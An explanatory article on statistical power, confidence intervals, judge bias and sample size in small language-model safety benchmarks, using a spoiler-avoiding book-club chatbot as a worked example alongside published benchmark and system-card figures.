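# Statistical power, judge bias and overclaiming in small safety benchmarks for language models

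## What does a safety benchmark measure, and where does error enter?

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed list of requests and a rule for marking the responses. Researchers give the requests to a model, mark each response as harmful or acceptable, and publish the share marked harmful or the share marked acceptable. Companies include these figures in the documents that accompany a new model, academic groups use them to argue that a training method works, and outside evaluators use them to rank models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 such benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass-or-fail share, typically with no indication of how uncertain it is. The lists often contain only a few hundred requests, and another language model often marks the responses. A claim that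 one model is safer than another can therefore depend on how a language model marked a dozen responses.

### From a list of prompts to one percentage

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for book clubs, and its one absolute rule is never to reveal a novel's ending. To test it, an evaluator writes 200 prompts asking for an ending, such as "I'm on chapter four, just tell me who did it."

The evaluator then sends each prompt to the chatbot and saves the reply. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from the more likely candidates. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and the murderer's name on the next.

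The responses are then graded. One person can read 200 in an afternoon but not 20,000, so the evaluator uses a judge, which is either a second language model or a classifier trained for the task. The judge is meant to mark a response as harmful if it reveals an ending. Most cases are easy, but the judge must also decide whether to mark ambiguous responses, such as "Keep an eye on the gardener," as harmful.

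In the last step, the evaluator averages the judge's labels. The judge marks 24 of the 200 responses as harmful, so the evaluator reports a harm rate of 12%.

People who want a spoiler tend to try again, though, and many benchmarks account for this by making several attempts at each request. Suppose the evaluator tries each of 200 requests five times, rewording it each time, and the judge marks 120 of the 1,000 responses as harmful. The harm rate per response is still 12%. If those 120 responses come from 70 different requests, the attack success rate, which is the share of requests with at least one harmful response, is 35%. The two rates are equal when each request is tried only once.

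A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, yet it gets a perfect score of zero on both harm rate and attack success rate. To catch this, the evaluator also needs a list of, say, 100 harmless questions that look a little like the forbidden ones ("Does the dog in chapter one have a name?"). The share the chatbot refuses is its over-refusal rate. Our book-club chatbot refuses 9 of the 100, and the chatbot that refuses everything scores 100%. Any change that makes a model more reluctant across the board will improve the harm rate and worsen over-refusal, without making the model any better at distinguishing spoilers from harmless questions. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer et al., 2025) lists neglect of this trade-off among the common faults of safety evaluations. Some developers report both measures, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where one chart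 compares safe handling of harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones.

To interpret a harm rate of 12%, a reader needs to know that it means 12% of responses to these 200 prompts, at these sampling settings, under this judge's rule. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate its estimand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, since changing the attack procedure, scoring rule or sampling will change the rate even if the model stays the same.

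Kaur uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 as an example. Anthropic reported that on four of 328 prompts (1.2%), the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. If a prompt counted when any one of its responses failed, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the share of bad responses matters most to them, but it can't be worked out from the card.

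### The common sets and their sizes

Four public sets are used often. Beyer and colleagues give their sizes in an appendix: AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, HarmBench has 400 and StrongREJECT has 313, while XSTest has 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, plus 200 harmful ones for contrast. XSTest's harmless requests are the usual test of over-refusal.

Even these counts vary between papers, so two papers that both report HarmBench results may not have run the same test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, quotes HarmBench's creators as counting 510 behaviours. The count of 400 leaves out 110 of these, which pair the text with an image. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), on training models to refuse more selectively, lists 602 HarmBench rows. *PolicyAlign* (2026), on training models directly from written safety policies, gives AdvBench's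 size as 500.

Many researchers use only part of a prompt set, because attacks that search for a working prompt can take a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. With 40 prompts, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the score.

All four sets are still in use in 2026. *PolicyAlign*, from June, uses AdvBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest, and *Safety for Whom?*, from September, uses HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest. Researchers also still subsample the sets. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) uses 100 AdvBench requests, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, starts from 200 HarmBench behaviours. Outside evaluators have used some of the same sets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) includes a table of Stanford's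 HELM Safety scores that covers HarmBench and XSTest.

The largest developers have partly moved away from the older prompts because their models now pass most of them. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used StrongREJECT without the examples that all its models already handled safely. By September 2026, its main safety tables drew on difficult conversations from its own products and on attacks written by its own attacker models. SpaceXAI still runs StrongREJECT, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model complied with 3.9% of the suite, against 1.5% for Grok 4.5. The company gives no sample size or margin of error for either figure. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, so SpaceXAI must have done something other than count one response to each request. It could have used several attempts per request, a different selection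 of requests or a graded score, and each of those is a different estimand.

### Chance, in coin tosses

A rise from 1.5% to 3.9% could be a real change or luck. The terms for discussing which it is are easiest to learn with coin flips.

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, you will usually get a few more or fewer than 50 heads. The standard error is the typical size of that miss over many repeats of the 100 tosses, which is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 tosses it falls to about 1.6, so ten times as many tosses make the estimate only about three times as precise.

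Suppose a coin whose true rate of heads is unknown gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from just under 50% to just under 70%. Any single interval either contains the true rate or does not. The 95% describes the method, which would capture the true rate about 95 times in 100 if we repeated the experiment many times.

The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed, in either direction. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, it is about 6%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so 60 heads just misses. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the coin is fair, but that probability also depends on how common unfair coins are.

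Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect, such as a bias in a coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, an experimenter who tosses it 100 times and tests at the 5% significance level will detect the bias a little less than half the time. With 200 tosses, the power is nearly 80%, the level researchers usually aim for. A result of "no significant difference" from a low-power study is therefore weak evidence that there is no difference.

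Each prompt in a benchmark is like a coin toss, with a harmful response as heads, except that some prompts are much harder than others and many resemble each other. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse in words also refuse when they act through software tools, reports that with about 252 observations per model and condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. A small set can be enough when the effect is large. The long-context study, which had only 100 AdvBench requests, compared harmful goals stated outright in a text with goals that the model had to piece together. Averaged over 15 models, the share of safe responses differed by 44.4 points in the shortest texts, with a 95% interval from 40.4 to 48.4.

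Most authors do not report enough for readers to tell these situations apart. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Uncertainty can be reported without much trouble. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, repeats its whole main table with 95% intervals, including those for XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

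### Error that more data cannot remove

The error described so far is random, and it shrinks as the number of tosses grows. More tosses do not remove systematic error. If the person recording the results writes down "heads" whenever the coin rolls under the sofa, a million tosses will produce a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number, and the interval does not reflect this error. Both kinds of error can enter a safety score at four points: the choice of prompts, the random generation of responses, the grading, and the selection of what to report.

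Another evaluator's 200 spoiler requests would have given a slightly different count by chance. But if all 200 concern detective novels, adding 2,000 more about detective novels will not show how the chatbot handles romances. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which their designers wanted them to resemble. How often each kind of request occurs also matters. Yu and colleagues weighted refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, by how common each topic was in a collection of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, but the estimated exposure was about seven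 times higher for the hateful and toxic material. Dropping the easy prompts, as OpenAI did with StrongREJECT, also makes every model look worse without any change in the models.

Sampling tokens also adds noise. The abstract of *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 conference post, criticises evaluators for treating models as if they always gave the same output, although sampling and even hardware cause variation. Evaluators can remove most of this noise by setting the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, to zero, so that the model picks the most likely token each time. But this changes the estimand, because users may be talking to the model at a different temperature. Beyer and colleagues list reliance on temperature zero alone as one of the field's weaknesses, along with often unreported differences in chat templates (the hidden formatting around each message)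 and quantization (the rounding of a model's internal numbers to save memory).

Judges sometimes pass unsafe answers and sometimes fail safe ones. When one of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models did worse than its predecessor on the filtered StrongREJECT, OpenAI traced some of the failures to the grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real decline. Consistent errors matter more than occasional ones. If the book-club judge always passes hints about the gardener, every chatbot will look safer than it is, and the chatbot that hints most often will benefit most.

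The last source of error, and the hardest to see from outside, is the selection of which results to report. In the Grok 4.6 card, compliance on SpaceXAI's own battery of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, while compliance on StrongREJECT rose. SpaceXAI reported both results. Had it reported only one, readers would have formed a clear impression that depended on which one it chose. Averaging scores can hide just as much as omitting them. In the Future of Life Institute's table, Grok-4 has an overall safety score of 0.84 out of 1, which is the average of four scores above 0.9 and a 0.40 on HarmBench.

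### A claim to test

All four of these problems can affect tests of the contested claim that a model is safer if it reasons before it answers. Many current models write a reasoning trace, which the user may or may not see, before the final answer. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card, as it did in the GPT-5.2 card nine months earlier, that reasoning helps its models follow the company's safety rules and resist attempts to get round them. A looser version of the claim is about models that keep up an inner monologue throughout a conversation. The claim is plausible, because a model that first works out the purpose of a request is more likely to notice a disguised one. Researchers test it on the familiar prompt sets. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety from past cases as well as rules, uses AdvBench, StrongREJECT, another set of 300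 harmful requests and the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest.

Suppose the publisher switches on reasoning in the book-club chatbot and the count of spoilers drops from 24 to 16 out of 200. The publisher could announce "a third fewer spoilers", but the difference is only eight responses. A second run with the same settings might have given 21, or the prompts might happen to be the sort of puzzle that reasoning helps with. The judge might score a response more leniently if it sounds thoughtful, and the publisher might have tried three reasoning settings and announced the best. If refusals of the harmless questions rose from 9 to 20 at the same time, spoilers may have dropped simply because the chatbot refuses more often.

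## How uncertain is a harm rate measured on a few hundred prompts?

The book-club chatbot gave away the ending in 24 of 200 responses, a harm rate of 12%. Another evaluator with 200 prompts of the same kind might well have counted 20 or 29. The likely spread in these counts depends on the number of prompts and the harm rate.

### The standard error and the usual interval

Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and call the true harm rate p. The average score is then p. A harmful response, which turns up with probability p, lies 1 − p above that average, and a harmless one lies p below it. Averaging the squared distances gives the variance of a single response, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the count of harmful responses among n has variance np(1 − p). Turning the count into a rate means dividing by n, which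 divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true p is unknown, so evaluators use the measured rate in its place. For 24 out of 200, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) over repeated studies, and 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 7.5% to 16.5%.

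Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for language-model benchmarks and suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. The formula above applies only to pass-or-fail marks. If a judge gives partial credit, the evaluator should compute the variance from the scores themselves.

Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo complains that AI companies usually plot one standard error on either side of the score, often without a label. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time. For the book-club chatbot, it would run from 9.7% to 14.3%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

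Miller's framework assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Someone who cared only about these exact 200 prompts, as hardly anyone does, would face less uncertainty, because only the chatbot's random choice of words would vary.

### Four intervals for the same result

If a model responds harmfully to 75 of 150 prompts, its measured harm rate is 50%, with a standard error of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% normal interval from 42% to 58%. The result is therefore consistent with a model that complies less than half the time or more than half the time. Halving the interval's width would take 600 prompts.

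If another model responds harmfully to 6 of 300 prompts, the standard error is only 0.8 points and the normal interval runs from 0.4% to 3.6%. This interval is narrower, but its top is more than eight times its bottom. It is also too low, because the evaluator calculated the standard error from the measured rate. If the true rate were 4%, the standard error for 300 prompts would be 1.13 points, and a measured rate of 2% would be 1.8 standard errors too low, which is not unusual. The normal interval still excludes 4% because it uses the smaller standard error for a rate of 2%.

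The Wilson interval, from 1927, fixes this by testing each candidate rate with that rate's own standard error. It keeps every p for which the measured rate r lies within 1.96 standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

( r + z²/2n ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 6 harmful responses to 300 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.9% to 4.3%. It extends further above the measured rate of 2% than below it.

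The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. When six responses are harmful, its upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which six or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. However, the interval is usually wider than it needs to be.

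A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each harm rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, k harmful responses out of n give a beta distribution for the true rate, with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. Cutting 2.5% off each end leaves a 95% credible interval. If one accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is not a valid reading of a confidence interval. A uniform prior is slightly odd for a modern chatbot because it treats a harm rate of 90% as just as plausible as one of 1%, but with 300 prompts it has little effect on the result.

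| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% | 42.1% to 57.9% |
| 6 of 300 | 0.4% to 3.6% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 0.7% to 4.3% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% | 0.01% to 1.2% |

At a harm rate of 50%, the choice of interval method hardly matters. Near zero, where most safety scores for current models lie, the normal interval differs from those given by the other methods, and it has zero width when no responses are harmful. It can also include impossible values. For example, 3 harmful responses in 300 give a range from −0.1% to 2.1%.

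### How often the intervals miss

When the normal interval misses the true harm rate, it usually makes the model look safer than it is. If the true rate is 2% and many evaluators each test 300 prompts, about 6% of them will get an interval entirely below the true rate, and fewer than 1% will get one entirely above it. Most misses are low because an evaluator who happens to see few harmful responses gets both a low estimate and a narrow interval.

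Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), used simulation to measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 artificial datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The nominal 95% normal interval had 92.5% coverage with 100 questions and less with fewer. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed data thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

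The simulation that found a shortfall of 2.5 points spread the true rates evenly, so most of them were far from zero. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated twelve fixed pass rates, seven of them within 10 points of 0 or 100%. The normal interval covered the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. At the worst combination of rate and sample size, its coverage was 17%. The Wilson interval averaged about 95% coverage at every sample size and never fell below 91%. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

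Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than the title of the Bowyer paper suggests. Miller had large benchmarks in mind, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe to use, because that depends on the context. For safety scores, the expected number of harmful responses is a better guide than the number of prompts. If the true rate is 0.2%, about 14% of runs with 1,000 prompts will produce no harmful responses, and the normal interval for each of those runs will be zero to zero. Splitting a score into categories makes each rate less certain. If a developer reports 400 prompts as eight harm rates, each rate rests on about 50 prompts and needs its own interval.

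All four intervals assume that the labels are correct. For small samples graded by a judge, Arawjo also proposes prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random subset of the responses, and their disagreements with the judge are used to estimate its bias and correct the overall score. But the subset is itself a small sample, and its uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels.

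Correcting a judge's scores against human grades can widen the margin of error considerably. Suppose a judge grades 300 responses, people grade 25 of them, and the squared correlation between the two sets of grades is 0.4, the lowest value at which Arawjo considers a judge worth using. By the formula in the paper, the corrected score is about as precise as 40 human grades. A harm rate of 12% would then have a margin of roughly 10 percentage points, compared with 3.7 if calculated from the raw judge scores.

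### When the evaluator finds nothing

The best possible result is no harmful outputs at all, and the normal interval cannot handle it. The calculation that works is simpler. If the true harm rate is p, the probability that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

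For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run on 300 prompts bounds the harm rate at about 1%, and a clean run on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts would bound over-refusal at 1.2%. (The table above has slightly higher limits for 0 of 300 because its intervals reserve 2.5% for each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top, which makes sense when the only question is how bad things could be.)

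Kaur applies this calculation to the public prompt sets. If a model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. For the largest set in Kaur's audit, which has 2,100 prompts, the same result gives an upper bound of 0.14%. These bounds are useful and easy for a developer to publish.

A model with a harm rate below the 0.57% bound could still produce many harmful responses. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would give about 1,000 per million such requests, and Kaur calculates that it would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. It would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time. An evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to bring this model's chance of passing them all below 5%, compared with 299 for a model with a true rate of 1%.

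Those percentages are the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes. The chance that a model that passed has that rate is different, because it also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Kaur therefore asks how much a clean result should change the beliefs of someone undecided between two rates, one half the other. According to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most often claim is a 50% reduction.

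Finding no harmful responses in a few hundred prompts is strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones. If a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, finding none in 520 prompts shifts the odds to nearly 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds to only 1.3 to 1, because even the higher rate would produce half a harmful response on average. At 0.01% and 0.005%, the odds barely move.

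The strength of the evidence depends on which two rates are compared. The same clean run would be overwhelming evidence against a rate of 5%, for instance. But 520 prompts can't separate any two very low rates well, because a model with either rate would nearly always pass.

Kaur also compares finding no harmful responses with finding one. On 520 prompts, both results support a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would average about five harmful responses. Finding none is 1.4 times as strong as evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. A single harmful response supports the higher rate only when the rates being compared are lower. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, it supports 0.1%, with 1.7 times the weight that finding none gives to 0.05%.

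Adding prompts is a slow way to learn about rare harms. A tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 clean prompts when the higher of the two rates being compared is 1%, about 4,600 when it is 0.1% and about 46,000 when it is 0.01%. Better attacks help more. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of an expert whose attack campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the expert sends, and someone has to measure the 90% success rate on a model already known to be unsafe.

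### Prompts that resemble each other

So far, we have assumed that the prompts are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 spoiler requests cover 20 novels, with ten phrasings for each. If the chatbot refuses to reveal a given ending however the reader asks, the evaluator learns little more from the ten phrasings than from one.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if responses about the same novel are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always identical. The variance of the sum of m results from one group is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times a variance. The total is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent results. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size.

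For groups of ten and a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 spoiler requests are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. The 95% normal-approximation interval around 12% widens from 7.5–16.5% to 5.8–18.2%. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, the effective sample size is 36, and the interval runs from 1.4% to 22.6%. Kaur notes that with groups of 25, even a ρ of 0.1 cuts the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one.

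A run with no harmful responses is also weaker evidence when prompts are similar, because similar prompts tend to pass together. As a rough guide, if AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a ρ of 0.1, the upper bound on the harm rate after such a run would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in these formulas is only an approximation, and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

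An evaluator who already has the results can skip the assumption about ρ. Miller's clustered standard error takes each pair of responses in the same group, multiplies their distances from the overall average, and adds these products to the ordinary variance:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all pairs within groups, of (score − average) × (other score − average), counting each pair twice

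If responses in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the standard error is larger than it would be if they were independent. In results from Anthropic models, Miller found that it was 10% larger on one reading-comprehension test and three times as large on another, DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, where each maths problem appears in several languages.

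*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that the ordinary 95% interval can be far too narrow when problems share templates. Qiu tested a small maths model on school maths problems in which each template comes in many versions with different names and numbers. The model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten versions each of ten templates. The interval stayed the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

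Templates are an extreme case, with a ρ of about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that a typical ρ was under 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. These are tests of maths and programming, so the numbers do not carry over to safety prompts. The ρ for a safety set built by inserting different crimes into one jailbreak template could be closer to either value.

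The clustered correction can also be unreliable in small samples, because it uses the groups in the data to estimate how much groups differ. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval reached its nominal coverage when data were scarce, while the interval from a Bayesian model of the groups did. Qiu resampled whole groups, and the resulting intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, because data from a single project contain no information about how projects differ.

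As an alternative, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%, but for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates was still only 76%. Attack success rate is the same kind of statistic, so this widening may not be enough for it.

Responses to the same prompt also form a group. The Claude 2 model card reports 4 bad prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt. Taking prompts as the unit, Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. An interval for the 1,640 responses is harder to calculate, partly because the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. The card also mentions that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were bad, which suggests that responses to the same prompt were correlated. If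 ρ were 0.5, the 1,640 responses would be equivalent to about 550 independent ones.

### What no interval covers

A correct interval, adjusted for groups, is for the harm rate in the population from which the evaluator drew the prompts. In Miller's framework that population is imaginary, and for safety benchmarks it is hard to say what it would contain. People wrote or collected prompts that seemed suitable, rather than sampling them at random from the requests a chatbot will receive.

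Kaur gives the deliberately extreme example of a model that fails only on a type of request that makes up almost none of the benchmark and almost all of real use. The model will nearly always pass the benchmark despite failing on almost all of its users' requests. A run with no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use unless we assume some link between the test prompts and real requests. In a milder case, the book-club chatbot may never reveal endings when readers ask for them outright but still reveal them when asked to compare two novels.

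Most real users never ask for anything harmful, so a harm rate measured on only harmful requests will overstate how often a typical user sees a harmful response. The same rate may greatly understate how often persistent attackers with new methods get one.

Reweighting can help when the evaluator knows how the test differs from the target. Qiu's subsets of programming tasks gave scores 3 to 4 points too low, because choosing projects with equal probability over-represented the small ones. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of the error, but Qiu could do this only because the full list of 500 tasks was available for comparison. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks on chatbots, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Testing on a second benchmark is a poor substitute, because Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench differ from each other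 about as much as either differs from ordinary chatbot traffic.

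## How many prompts does it take to show that one model is safer than another?

Suppose the book-club publisher is choosing between two new chatbots and tests each on 300 spoiler requests. The first reveals the ending in 60 responses (20%) and the second in 36 (12%). The 95% confidence intervals are 15.5% to 24.5% for the first and 8.3% to 15.7% for the second. The evidence for a difference between the chatbots is fairly strong, even though these intervals overlap slightly.

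If the two true rates were equal, the first chatbot's score would have to be well above its true rate and the second's well below, in the same test. That is less likely than either error alone. Because the two variances add up, the standard error of the difference is

SE of difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Here the standard errors of the two scores are 2.3 and 1.9 percentage points, which combine to a standard error of 3.0 points for the difference. The difference of 8 points is 2.7 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.7% and a 95% interval of 2.2 to 13.8 points. Miller notes that anyone can do this calculation from two published scores and their standard errors, even if the models answered different questions.

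Two 95% confidence intervals are separate only when the difference between the estimates exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). If the standard errors are equal, this threshold is 41% larger than the difference needed for significance. Intervals that don't overlap therefore indicate a significant difference, but a difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap.

### The sample-size formula

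To plan a comparison, an evaluator has to choose a difference worth detecting. The result will count as significant at the two-sided 5% level if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With n prompts per model, this gives

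n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ) / (p_A − p_B)²

| True harm rates | Difference | Prompts per model | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 12% | 8 points | 326 | 65 and 39 |
| 10% and 7% | 3 points | about 1,350 | 135 and 95 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 points | about 4,670 | 47 and 23 |

The last comparison needs the most prompts, even though the second model is twice as safe as the first. Responses vary less when harm is rare, which reduces the number needed, but the difference between the models is 16 times smaller than in the first row, and the formula divides by the square of that difference. To detect a halving of a low harm rate, the number of prompts needed per model is roughly 47 divided by the higher rate. Comparing 0.1% with 0.05% therefore takes about 47,000 prompts per model.

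The publisher who switched on reasoning and saw spoilers drop from 12% to 8% had 200 prompts in each setting, but would need about 880 to detect a true change of that size. An evaluator would need about 710 prompts per model, with one response to each, to detect a true rise from 1.5% to 3.9%, the StrongREJECT figures for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts. All of these required sample sizes assume independent prompts, so an evaluator whose prompts come in related groups should multiply them by the design effect.

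### What the public sets can detect

Kaur calculated the power of eight public evaluation suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, using 8,000 simulated runs for each. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has a power of 18.7%, and AdvBench, with 520, has 22.6%. A 2,100-question version of SafetyBench has the highest, at 59.3%. A developer who had halved a 1% harm rate would therefore usually fail to show it on any of the better-known sets.

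These percentages appear to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so requires a smaller difference for significance (1.645 standard errors). In a two-sided test, the same formula gives about 13% for HarmBench, 15% for AdvBench and 47% for SafetyBench. According to Kaur, 80% power requires 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided test.

Kaur used only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all of them. With rates of 8% and 4%, half of the suites have enough power. The suites also measure different things. The XSTest figure (14.9%) concerns over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The audit therefore shows what a suite of a given size can detect, but it does not rank the suites.

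Comparing models is also harder than putting a limit on one model's harm rate. A run of 299 prompts with no harmful responses rules out a harm rate of 1%. Showing that one model's harm rate is half of another's 1% takes more than 15 times as many prompts for each model.

### Giving both models the same prompts

The formula above treats the two models' results as unrelated, but evaluators usually give both models the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for every model, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. Suppose the two book-club chatbots, with true rates of 20% and 12%, have these results on shared prompts:

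| | Second reveals the ending | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First reveals the ending** | 10% | 10% |
| **First does not** | 2% | 78% |

On 88% of the prompts the chatbots do equally well or equally badly, so those prompts give no evidence about which is safer. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the rest. If the chatbots were equally safe, each prompt on which they disagree would be equally likely to go against either one, like a fair coin toss. Suppose the first chatbot alone fails on 14 prompts and the second alone on 3. The probability of a split at least that lopsided in 17 fair tosses is 1.3%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes an approximation for larger counts, which is the square of the difference between the two counts divided by their sum. Here that gives 11²/17, or 7.1, which is significant at the 5% level because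 it is above 3.84.

Let b be the share of prompts that only the first model fails and c the share that only the second fails. The number of shared prompts for 80% power is then

n = ( 1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√( b + c − (b − c)² ) )² / (b − c)²

With b = 10% and c = 2%, the evaluator needs about 145 shared prompts, compared with 326 per model for separate sets. This reduction depends on the models tending to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, the models would disagree on 27% of prompts instead of 12%, and the evaluator would need about 330 shared prompts.

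Even with pairing, many prompts are needed when harm is rare. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails. Even then, the formula gives about 1,570 prompts for comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, which is three times the size of AdvBench. Two models that disagree on fewer than six prompts cannot differ significantly by the exact coin-toss test, because five disagreements that all favor the same model give a p-value of 6.25%.

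Miller gives a more general formula, which also covers partial credit and several responses per prompt:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

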